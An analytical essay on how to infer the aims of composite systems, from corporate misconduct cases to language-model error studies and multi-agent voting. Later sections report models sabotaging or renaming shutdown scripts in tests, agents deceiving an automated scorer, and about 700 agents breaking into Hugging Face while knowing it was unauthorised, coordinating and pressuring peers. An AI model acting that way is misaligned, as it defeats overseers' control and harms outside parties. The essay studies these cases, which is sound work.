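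A court can start with what a system reliably produces, but it can learn more by comparing different things that the same system produces. The Australian Institute of Professional Education, another college in the same loan scheme, engaged 35 firms to recruit students. Its enrolments soared, but it did not hire more staff to serve the new students, as it would have needed to if it had expected them to study. The institute also dismissed recruiters who brought in too few students, so it could evidently monitor recruiters when it wanted to, yet it did little to supervise how they found students.

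Captain Cook College's removal of its safeguards is stronger evidence. The college had introduced them because it knew what some agents did, so it would have had difficulty claiming ignorance afterwards. The change also lets a court compare the same company with and without the controls. The checks had worked, so an innocent explanation is less plausible than if they had been expensive and caught almost nobody. The college also gave part of the checking to agents who would lose their commission if a student withdrew.

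Justice Edelman accepted that the college did not want unsuitable students for their own sake, but held that it had chosen their enrolment, or the agents' misconduct, as a means of maximising profit. A counterfactual test of intention would probably give the same result for the enrolments, since the college would have had no reason to drop its checks if it could have earned the same income without enrolling unsuitable students. The students' debts were hardly a side effect either, because the college was paid through the loans that put the students in debt.

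Other cases fall between mistake and purpose. At a college called Empower, the regulator did not allege that any officer knew of specific misconduct, and there were no scripts telling recruiters to mislead people. But Empower used almost untrained recruiters on commission and helped pay for the laptops they offered as inducements. The judge found "callous indifference" to consumer protection, which Bant classes as probably a form of recklessness. Christiano's distinction between benign and malign has no category for recklessness, so the dosage tree that knowingly skipped a conversion to save computing time counts as benign, although a court would be unlikely to treat that as an honest mistake.

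### Keeping the system after the harm is known

Bant takes the idea that a company's response to harm reveals its intentions partly from the philosopher Peter French. In a 1984 paper on an airliner's crash into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, French argued that an organisation may become responsible for an accident it did not intend if it then fails to change the practices that caused it. Bant uses such a failure mainly as evidence of what the company intended. This seems safer, because a decision to ignore complaints in December does not by itself show what anybody intended in September.

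A calculation shows how such evidence accumulates. Suppose 100 companies have harmful practices, 80 by mistake and 20 on purpose, and that in each month after the first complaints, 70% of the remaining mistaken companies and 10% of the remaining deliberate ones stop. After three months, about two mistaken companies and 15 deliberate ones are still carrying on. The probability that a company with the harmful practice is doing it on purpose has risen from 20% to 87%.

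The calculation assumes that every mistaken company has a 70% chance of correcting the problem each month, regardless of earlier failures. But a company that could not correct it in the first month, perhaps because nobody had the authority, probably cannot do so in the second. Complaints may also fail to reach anyone who can act. The Australian Institute of Professional Education did not have this excuse, because the complaints went to the chief executive and still led to no significant change.

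The speed of a correction matters too. Boeing began work on a correction to MCAS after the first 737 MAX crash, but airlines were still flying with the old software when the second aircraft crashed. Beginning that work is evidence that Boeing did not intend to cause crashes, though it does not excuse the delay. This evidence concerns Boeing's aims rather than those of the software, which could not learn that anything was wrong.

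The test is therefore most useful when the system itself can receive a complaint, understand it and change. This adds to an account of function based on selection, because natural selection preserves whatever has worked without any information about the harm it does, whereas a company can keep a practice after reading a report about that harm. A consultation tree could be in the company's position if its top node received the patients' liver tests and could change how the nodes calculate doses. If only the hospitals can change the tree, their failure to do so is evidence about the hospitals.

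### Inferring purpose from results

The obvious objection is that Bant infers purpose from results. Some patients die in even a well-run cancer hospital, but the hospital does not aim at their deaths. The management theorist Stafford Beer defended an extreme form of the inference with the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", which Squishy Computer's *POSIWID* quotes. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do, but by that standard every persistent failure would be intentional.

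Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, suggests limiting the slogan to cases where bad results come from the incentives inside an organisation rather than from the difficulty of its task. This limit excludes the cancer hospital but still covers the colleges, whose agents earned money by enrolling people who should not have been students.

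Bant similarly argues that results alone do not settle what a company specifically intended, because a court must also examine the steps that led to them. The company can show that something broke. The cook may prove that a reliable food processor failed, or a relative may confess to sabotage. A prompt correction also supports a claim of mistake. But since a complex system rarely works by accident, Bant thinks it fair to make the company explain why it was ignorant of its own system.

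This answers the objection as long as we can identify the system independently of its results. Bant says that a system that operates according to its terms reveals an intention, and one that departs from them may reveal a mistake. But she infers those terms from what the company does, because written policies are often a sham. If every departure counts as part of the terms, the company can never make a mistake. Earlier versions of the system, payments and reactions to complaints provide some independent evidence, and Captain Cook College was an easy case because all three were available. A company that had never had any safeguards would be harder to judge on its first bad result.

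The burden of proof also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A court can reasonably make a company explain itself, because the company has the records and has taken the money. But a presumption of guilt does not help an engineer decide whether to correct a table or remove a malicious node.

### List and Pettit on group agents

Bant's model shows how to find a company's intention but does not explain why a group should count as an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer an explanation in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent is anything that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on the basis of both. This is a functional definition, and a group can meet it if its members organise themselves suitably.

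List and Pettit argue that such a group's judgements are not just those of a majority of its members. In their example, from legal scholarship, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. All three agree that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
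|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. In a 2002 paper, List and Pettit proved a more general result about groups that have to judge two independent propositions and their conjunction. No procedure can always give complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, counts all the members equally, and settles every proposition by the same rule.

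To be consistent, a group has to relax one of these conditions. The judges could vote only on the contract and the breach and let the conclusion follow. The court would then find the defendant liable although two of its three members disagree. List and Pettit conclude that we cannot replace talk about the group's judgement on a question with talk about its members' judgements on that question. They do not think this requires a separate group mind, since the members' attitudes and the way they organise themselves still determine everything the group thinks.

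A consultation tree often works this way. The top node asks some copies about the contract and others about the breach, then draws the conclusion. It may therefore give an answer that most of the copies would reject if they saw the whole question, even if none of them has made a logical error or wants to mislead anyone. Asking each node what it thinks of the final answer would be a poor way to find out what the tree is doing.

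A defender of the deflationary reading can reply that this is still only shorthand for claims about individuals. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when we say a group is determined to do something, we mean that all or most of its members are. The case of the three judges shows that this translation is too simple, but the defender can offer a longer one: three people agreed to vote on two questions and to accept whatever followed, and they did so. Beyond that, there seems to be no fact about what the court believes. Justice Edelman's "as though" is compatible with this view.

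A deflationist can accept the longer translation and still use Bant's test. The claim that the college intended to profit from unsuitable students would then be shorthand for facts about what its staff did, what the agents earned and which checks managers stopped. The translation need not include anyone who had that intention, and the regulator did not have to identify such a person at Empower. But these translations refer to people, and nobody doubts that people have intentions. If the members are copies of a model, the translation refers to nodes whose aims are as much in question as the tree's.

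## Random and systematic errors in language models

Most nodes in any consultation tree that engineers are likely to build will be language models, and researchers can test a language model in ways that no court can test a company. They can ask it the same question 30 times and see whether it makes the same mistakes, or change one sentence of its instructions and run the same task another thousand times.

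Asking a system the same question repeatedly might reveal whether it has an aim. If it is pursuing a goal of its own, its errors should go in the same direction every time, but if it is merely confused, they should vary in direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement to study whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

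### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two systems each answer it five times.

| System | Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 7, 13, 10, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 5.2 | 100% |
| Consistent | 13, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

Bias is the gap between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their own average. Together they make up the whole of the mean squared error:

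error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a system's error that comes from variance. It describes the kind of errors a system makes, regardless of how many. The researchers compare failures dominated by bias to classic misalignment, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

The consistent system, which misses by exactly 3 every time, looks misaligned by this standard but may only be using a misprinted table. Consistency does not prove an aim, because a mistaken system can be as consistent as a malicious one. The mistaken and malicious dosage trees both recommend 308 milligrams for the 70-kilogram patient however often a doctor asks, so both have a bias of 168 milligrams and no variance.

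Inconsistent errors do not rule out a harmful aim either. Suppose a node is trying to injure this patient but, to avoid suspicion, gives a harmful answer on only 1% of occasions, chosen at random. Its average answer is 141.68 milligrams, which is almost right. The squared bias is 2.8 and the variance about 279, so the measure classes 99% of the error as random. A node that does this with probability p always has an incoherence of 1 − p, so the less often it gives a harmful answer, the more its behaviour resembles an accident.

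### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on difficult science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answering questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

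The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. In multiple-choice tests there is no obvious distance between answer B and answer D, so they asked the models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the probability that each option was correct, then used a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In SWE-bench they recorded which of a program's tests each attempted repair passed. If a program has four tests and the model's repairs always fail the same one, all of the model's error is bias, but if each repair fails one test at random, 75% of the error is variance.

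In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because this might simply reflect harder questions calling for longer reasoning, the team also compared answers to the same question that had more reasoning than the median with those that had less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer group. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them, though this effect was much smaller.

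The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were slightly less consistent or about the same, and the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions.

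Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to act as optimisers, an experiment that bears on the structural reading. The networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. On that account, a part can be an optimiser with the right goal and still fail often, which Christiano's definition of alignment allows.

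### Objections to the measure

A few days after the paper appeared, the LessWrong writer RobertM criticized it in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He considered a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. The model counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, but it is hardly ever wrong. Its incoherence is therefore no reason to think it would be bad at pursuing a goal contrary to ours.

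RobertM also objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment missed the bottom of the bowl because they could not follow the path, so their bias is not evidence of a different goal. The misprinted table raises the same problem. The objection seems decisive against reading bias as a sign of misalignment, but it does not affect the finding about longer reasoning.

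Members of the team replied under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team also revised its blog post, which now describes the relationship between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. But it defended the decomposition on the grounds that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error, and it wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like.

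Hägele and colleagues also denied that they had ruled out by assumption a model that schemes against its users. They said such a model would consistently produce an outcome people did not want, so its failures would appear as bias. That is true of a schemer that pushes every answer the same way, but not of the node that poisons at random, or of a schemer that behaves perfectly until it meets a situation that the test did not include. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

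Another critic doubted the result about reasoning length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the way the questions are written would make errors more varied as reasoning gets longer, whichever model answers them. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule this out, because only one of the two groups compared contains long chains.

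The disagreement about coherence matters particularly for composite systems. The paper also reports an older survey in which people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models. When one group judged an entity more intelligent, other people judged it less coherent. A commenter agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Coherence in this sense means that a system's parts work towards the same purpose, which is close to what Christiano required before he would say that a tree has a single aim. A company could lack this kind of coherence and still make the same mistake every time.

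An older line of research began with consistent failures. By 2022, researchers were using the term "goal misgeneralisation" for a trained system that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In their best-known example, researchers moved the coin in CoinRun levels, and the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Repeating an ordinary level would never have exposed this failure, because the agent made no errors there to decompose into random and systematic parts.

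### Reliability amplification

A tree can deal with random failures more easily than systematic ones, because copies can correct each other's random failures. Christiano's reliability amplification relies on this. In *Universality and security amplification*, he writes that it could probably reduce the chance of a destructive urge from one in a million for a single copy to one in a billion for the group.

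In his simplest scheme, which he published in 2016, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among the most popular. The hope is that two good copies will usually recognise each other's proposals and outvote a bad one. If each copy independently fails 10% of the time, a simple majority fails with probability

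3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Rarer failures shrink by a larger factor, so that one in a thousand becomes about three in a million. This could offset the decay that otherwise sets in as a tree grows. Suppose that each round of amplification triples the failure rate, and that three whole teams then vote. The vote more than makes up for the increase if the rate was below roughly one in 27 to begin with.

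Christiano pointed out that voting is harder when there is no unique right answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. On a long project, the group may also adopt one copy's plan that no other copy can continue. The members also need roughly equal abilities, because a malign superintelligence that two humans could outvote would probably persuade them before the vote.

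All of this assumes that the failures are independent. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for three voters whose failures are not. Let P be the chance that any one copy gets a particular question wrong. If P varies from question to question, and the copies err independently once P is fixed, a majority is wrong with probability

𝔼[3P² − 2P³],

where 𝔼 is the average over questions. If P is always 10%, the result is 2.8%, as before. If P is 1 for a tenth of the questions and 0 for the rest, the copies are always right or wrong together and the result is 10%.

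Most real cases probably lie between these. Suppose each copy gets 86% of a difficult 5% of the questions wrong and 6% of the rest, so that its overall error rate is still 10%.

| How the copies err | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% on every question | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Mostly together on a difficult twentieth | 10% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

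In the middle row, going from three copies to nine barely changes the failure rate, and a million copies would do no better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that as the number of copies grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the share of questions on which a single copy is more likely to be wrong than right (plus half the share on which it is equally likely to be either). Here that share is 5%. On the difficult questions, voting makes failure more likely than using a single copy, with a majority of three wrong 95% of the time.

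The failure rate also depends on how votes are combined. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers nine workers who report to three leads, each of whom may pass on only the majority view of three workers. If each worker errs independently 10% of the time, the paper's formula gives a failure rate of 0.23%, compared with 0.09% when all nine vote together. The rate is higher with leads because their reports leave out how close each vote was. The top node of a consultation tree loses information in the same way, since it also receives only summaries.

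### Copies that fail together

Experiments suggest that language models share many of their errors, even when different companies built them. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models judged how bets on real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 91% of the time, but the actual majority was right 82.93% of the time. The models often failed on the same questions because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

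*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger vote, among 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A tempting wrong answer was enough to produce this agreement without any coordination among the models.

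Copies of a single model have even more in common. The teams in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had to predict a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The three observers of a teammate were all wrong at once far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, mostly because some teammates were hard for anyone to predict. A statistical model that included only this difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Mixing different models in a team removed some of the shared error, but not the part caused by this difficulty.

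Using many copies may therefore help very little. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the proportion of correct votes varies when the voters' errors are correlated. If the correlation between each pair of voters is 0.5, a thousand copies reduce this variation no more than two independent voters would.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. If a single copy's error is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 copies leaves an error that is 97% bias. A tree that pools its nodes' answers will therefore appear to fail more purposefully than any of its nodes, because its errors are more systematic, even though pooling has given it no purpose.

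This also explains why Christiano wants to keep any copy from seeing a whole corrupting argument. The other copies can outvote a random urge in one of them, but not an argument that would corrupt them all. Honest mistakes can also be random or systematic. If the leaf in the mistaken dosage tree misreads a number once, two more leaves will probably correct it, but if all three use the same false table, they will all answer 154 kilograms.

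### Models that resisted shutdown

Repeating a test can show that a failure is systematic, but not what caused it. To look for the cause, researchers can intervene by changing one part of the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes. The best-known recent example comes from a 2025 dispute about why some models resisted being switched off.

According to Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, the dispute began when the non-profit, which studies risks from AI agents, found that some leading models disabled the script that would have shut them down, even when explicitly told not to. In its test, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Either a drive to survive or uncertainty about which instruction mattered more would explain this.

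In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and say to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
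| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini after the machine wipes it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes Gemini look less compliant than it was, because the researchers counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to submit the answers early. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. But 16% of runs still failed after the warning, and in some of these Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

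The last row resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intention. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, resisting shutdown could no longer help it finish the task, and it stopped resisting. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of this version, and in all 500 runs with each of the clarified instructions.

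Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. It described the danger as accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm. One reader thought the warning had been clear enough, arguing that someone told to take a maths quiz and hand over their pen when asked would not hide the pen. A researcher answered that the situation was more like an escape room, where a player who is told that picking up the key will end the game may think this is part of the puzzle. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply after the warning, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

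Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They too thought the models resisted largely to finish their tasks, but they denied that ambiguity was the whole explanation. Telling the models that shutdown took precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's, which should carry more authority, had increased resistance. Harder maths problems had made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models were suspicious because the problems were easy. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own.

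The two sides agree on most of what an operator would want to know, but differ on how reassuring it is. A commenter argued that a model which resists shutdown because being off would stop it finishing a task is already reasoning in the dangerous way, since the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is importantly different from one that the model carries from task to task. Developers have a usable remedy if a sentence in the instructions can override the behaviour.

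The disagreement affects whether these models count as "trying to help". Gemini was working on the user's task and changed course when the user's priorities became clear. On the counterfactual reading, that is good evidence that it was trying to do what the user wanted. The evidence is weaker for a model that keeps resisting after a plain instruction, as some of Palisade's did. Christiano's test was whether an AI uses what it knows of its user's wishes to serve the user or to avoid correction. A model that renames the shutdown script to keep working on the user's maths problems seems to do a little of both.

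### Many small causes

A single prompt may be unusually favourable to one side, so later work varied many conditions at once. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings for actions that the people in charge had not authorised, such as deleting messages that proposed restrictions on the AI. They switched 12 features of these settings on and off at random. Six were "strategic" features, such as whether humans were watching, which would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date or an explicit request to avoid misaligned behaviour, did not change what such a system stood to gain.

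*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a study of more than 600,000 runs. Strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour, and between about 30% and 70% in many individual models. A conflict between the AI's goals and the humans' goals multiplied the odds of an unsanctioned action by about 1.5. The institute interprets this as evidence that the models act to some extent as if they had goals at odds with their users'. It also says that a different choice of features might have produced a different split, so the figure of one half should not be taken as a measure of how much these models scheme.

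It is also unclear why the features have the effects they do. A conflict of goals might give a model a motive for deleting a message, or it might just make the model notice that it could. This is a milder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that an agent's behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what it wants from how it reasons.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, examined individual cases in more detail. In one, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had to improve a company's letter asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the letter, or otherwise raised the alarm, in 65% of runs.

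Replacing the revelation with something dull reduced the rate to zero. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%, and it approached 3% only after several other reasons were removed too. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of letters to the company's board but in only 23% of letters to a regulator, a difference we would not expect if its motive were purely ethical. Kimi's own explanations did not settle why it disclosed the problem, because the reason it gave most often was not the one that made the most difference. If this is typical, it may be a mistake to look for one thing that even a single model is trying to do.

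*Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the same project, considers a model from the same family, Kimi K2 Thinking, that took shortcuts. The investigators found that it really did prefer options that took less effort. They found no evidence that it believed it was acting against the user's wishes, a belief that would make the shortcuts worse than lazy mistakes, but other possible explanations for the results limited their confidence. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives alone can produce behaviour that looks like a motive, as they may have done in the shutdown test.

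*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a model may make random errors because it lost track of information it had, failed to look for information it needed, or has badly calibrated values. To tell these causes apart, an investigator could repeat the crucial information just before the model acts, and then offer it a chance to ask for more. Any error that persists after both steps would count as a failure of values. The author expects few to persist, but has not run the experiment.

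### From one model to a tree

Most of this evidence concerns single models. The Hanabi teams and the voting experiments involve groups, but they measure whether members make the same errors, not what the group is working towards. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes how the shutdown dispute has continued, now partly over models that protect one another.

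The shutdown test would need changes before it could reveal much about a tree. Suppose the top node is clearly instructed that shutdown takes precedence, and it asks a leaf to make sure the answers get submitted. The leaf, which has never seen that instruction, renames the shutdown script. An investigator who changed only the top node's instructions would see the system disobey a plain order in run after run, and might well conclude that it has an aim. Giving the leaf the same instruction would be a better test. If the leaf then leaves the script alone, the operator needs to fix how the tree passes on instructions. If it still renames the script, the operator has a reason to look inside the leaf.

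## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do this. An agent is a running copy of a language model that can operate a computer and work on a task for hours or days. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages.

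Investigators of the incident had to judge the aims of a real composite system, made up of model copies, after it had done harm. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission. "One of its models" is nearly right, because about 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. But 700 running copies took part in the attack, and it is not obvious that they shared one aim.

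### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' motives. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Cotra also wrote the earlier account of amplification that uses a personal assistant as its example.

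Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

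Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the three investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed nested trees of further copies. The evidence about one composite of model copies therefore came through another composite, built on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that these readers made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and despite checking what they could, they could not rule out that the readers had lied. Using a consultation tree to find out what a group of models is trying to do requires trusting that the tree is trying to help.

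### What the agents wanted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. Each had to break into a practice program by a specified route and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve by the specified route. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to obtain the hidden text for any task without following the rules. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. They spent much of their later effort studying the scorer and trying to deceive it.

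Wijk and colleagues used their software to look for the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Accounts and infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploration in case something turned up | 44 |
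| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The software assigned each agent one main motive, labelling about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

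OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's forensic staff also inferred that the agents were looking for solutions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also describe an attempt to obtain the answers. That is a natural guess when agents taking a test break into a place that may hold the answers. But OpenAI also reports that most of the agents already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy the check they expected. The accounts therefore differ mainly about which of two overlapping motives to put first, and less about what happened.

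The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the text, so they could have submitted it and passed. This honest mistake explains why the attack did nothing for their scores, but not why the agents were willing to break into another company's systems.

### Assignments and sacrifices

The main message board began when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a larger reasoning budget appeared, and the first handed over its notes. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the second agent. Because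 the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The second agent did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, although the arrangement looks like a consultation tree with a top node. That agent sent some assignments connected with the attack and apparently lost interest when they turned up nothing useful for its own plan, and other agents took over the coordination. The group also developed rules that let an agent own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. One agent waited for objections before replacing another agent's missing file. A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. OpenAI says that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and that its members got in each other's way.

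Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One wrote "Please honor commit" to an agent that was trying to delay. An agent with a very large remaining budget worried about giving it up, then concluded "Sacrifice rational."

These sacrifices are the best evidence that some members had made the group's success an aim of their own. But the agents that made them often thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, but withdrew minutes before submitting its work because it decided the risk to its own score was too great. Wijk and colleagues write that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, but only 21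 of the 100 agents in the table gave this as a reason. Perhaps most joined for the sake of their own tasks and became helpful after joining. OpenAI describes such a drift and quotes an agent that noticed it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

### Knowledge in the agents' stated reasoning

Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for such passages and found them often. They found no agent that concluded the attack was a permitted part of the test.

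Few of the agents acted on this knowledge. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one that stayed out because it decided the activity was malicious, and *Deviant Machines* quotes another refusal, "clearly unethical. We won't". Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

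This evidence counts heavily against the attack being an innocent mistake. Christiano's apple-buyer does not know that H prefers oranges, whereas these agents knew that nobody had authorised the attack. In his terms, they had switched from acting under the description "what OpenAI wants" to acting under the description "what the scorer will accept", and some of them had noticed the difference. They do not quite match his example of an AI that plots in secret, because they rarely thought about hiding from people. They aimed their deception at the scorer, though some of it altered records that people would later read.

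An agent's statement that it is breaking the rules seems harder to dismiss than a statement that excuses its behavior. For example, Anthropic describes an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 caused harm on the real internet during a security test. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Taken at face value, this reasoning makes the harm an honest mistake, but Anthropic thought the model had disregarded or misread the evidence, and also wrote of recklessness.

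A model can also know something without writing it down at the time. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, reproduced parts of the incident with publicly available models. In 64 runs of one test, the model GLM 5.2 expressed doubts about hacking only twice, and went ahead both times. In 47 of those runs it worried that making up data would be deceptive, so it was not generally careless about right and wrong. In another test, agents rarely expressed ethical doubts while they worked, but when the researchers asked them afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong. If asking a system is how we find out what it believes, these agents knew they were doing wrong. It is much less clear whether that knowledge played any part in their decisions.

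One agent's reasoning is also weak evidence of what 700 agents were doing together. The messages are better evidence, because the agents coordinated through them. When one agent assigns another to look for information about the scorer, the second agent looks for it, whatever the first privately intended. By 10 July most of the messages concerned ways to trick the scorer, and by the following afternoon about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. An investigator can use these messages much as a court used Captain Cook College's commissions and missing phone calls, without first finding a member who had the whole plan in mind. But outsiders can do this only if somebody publishes the messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contained almost no verbatim reasoning from the models.

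### What the readings say about the group

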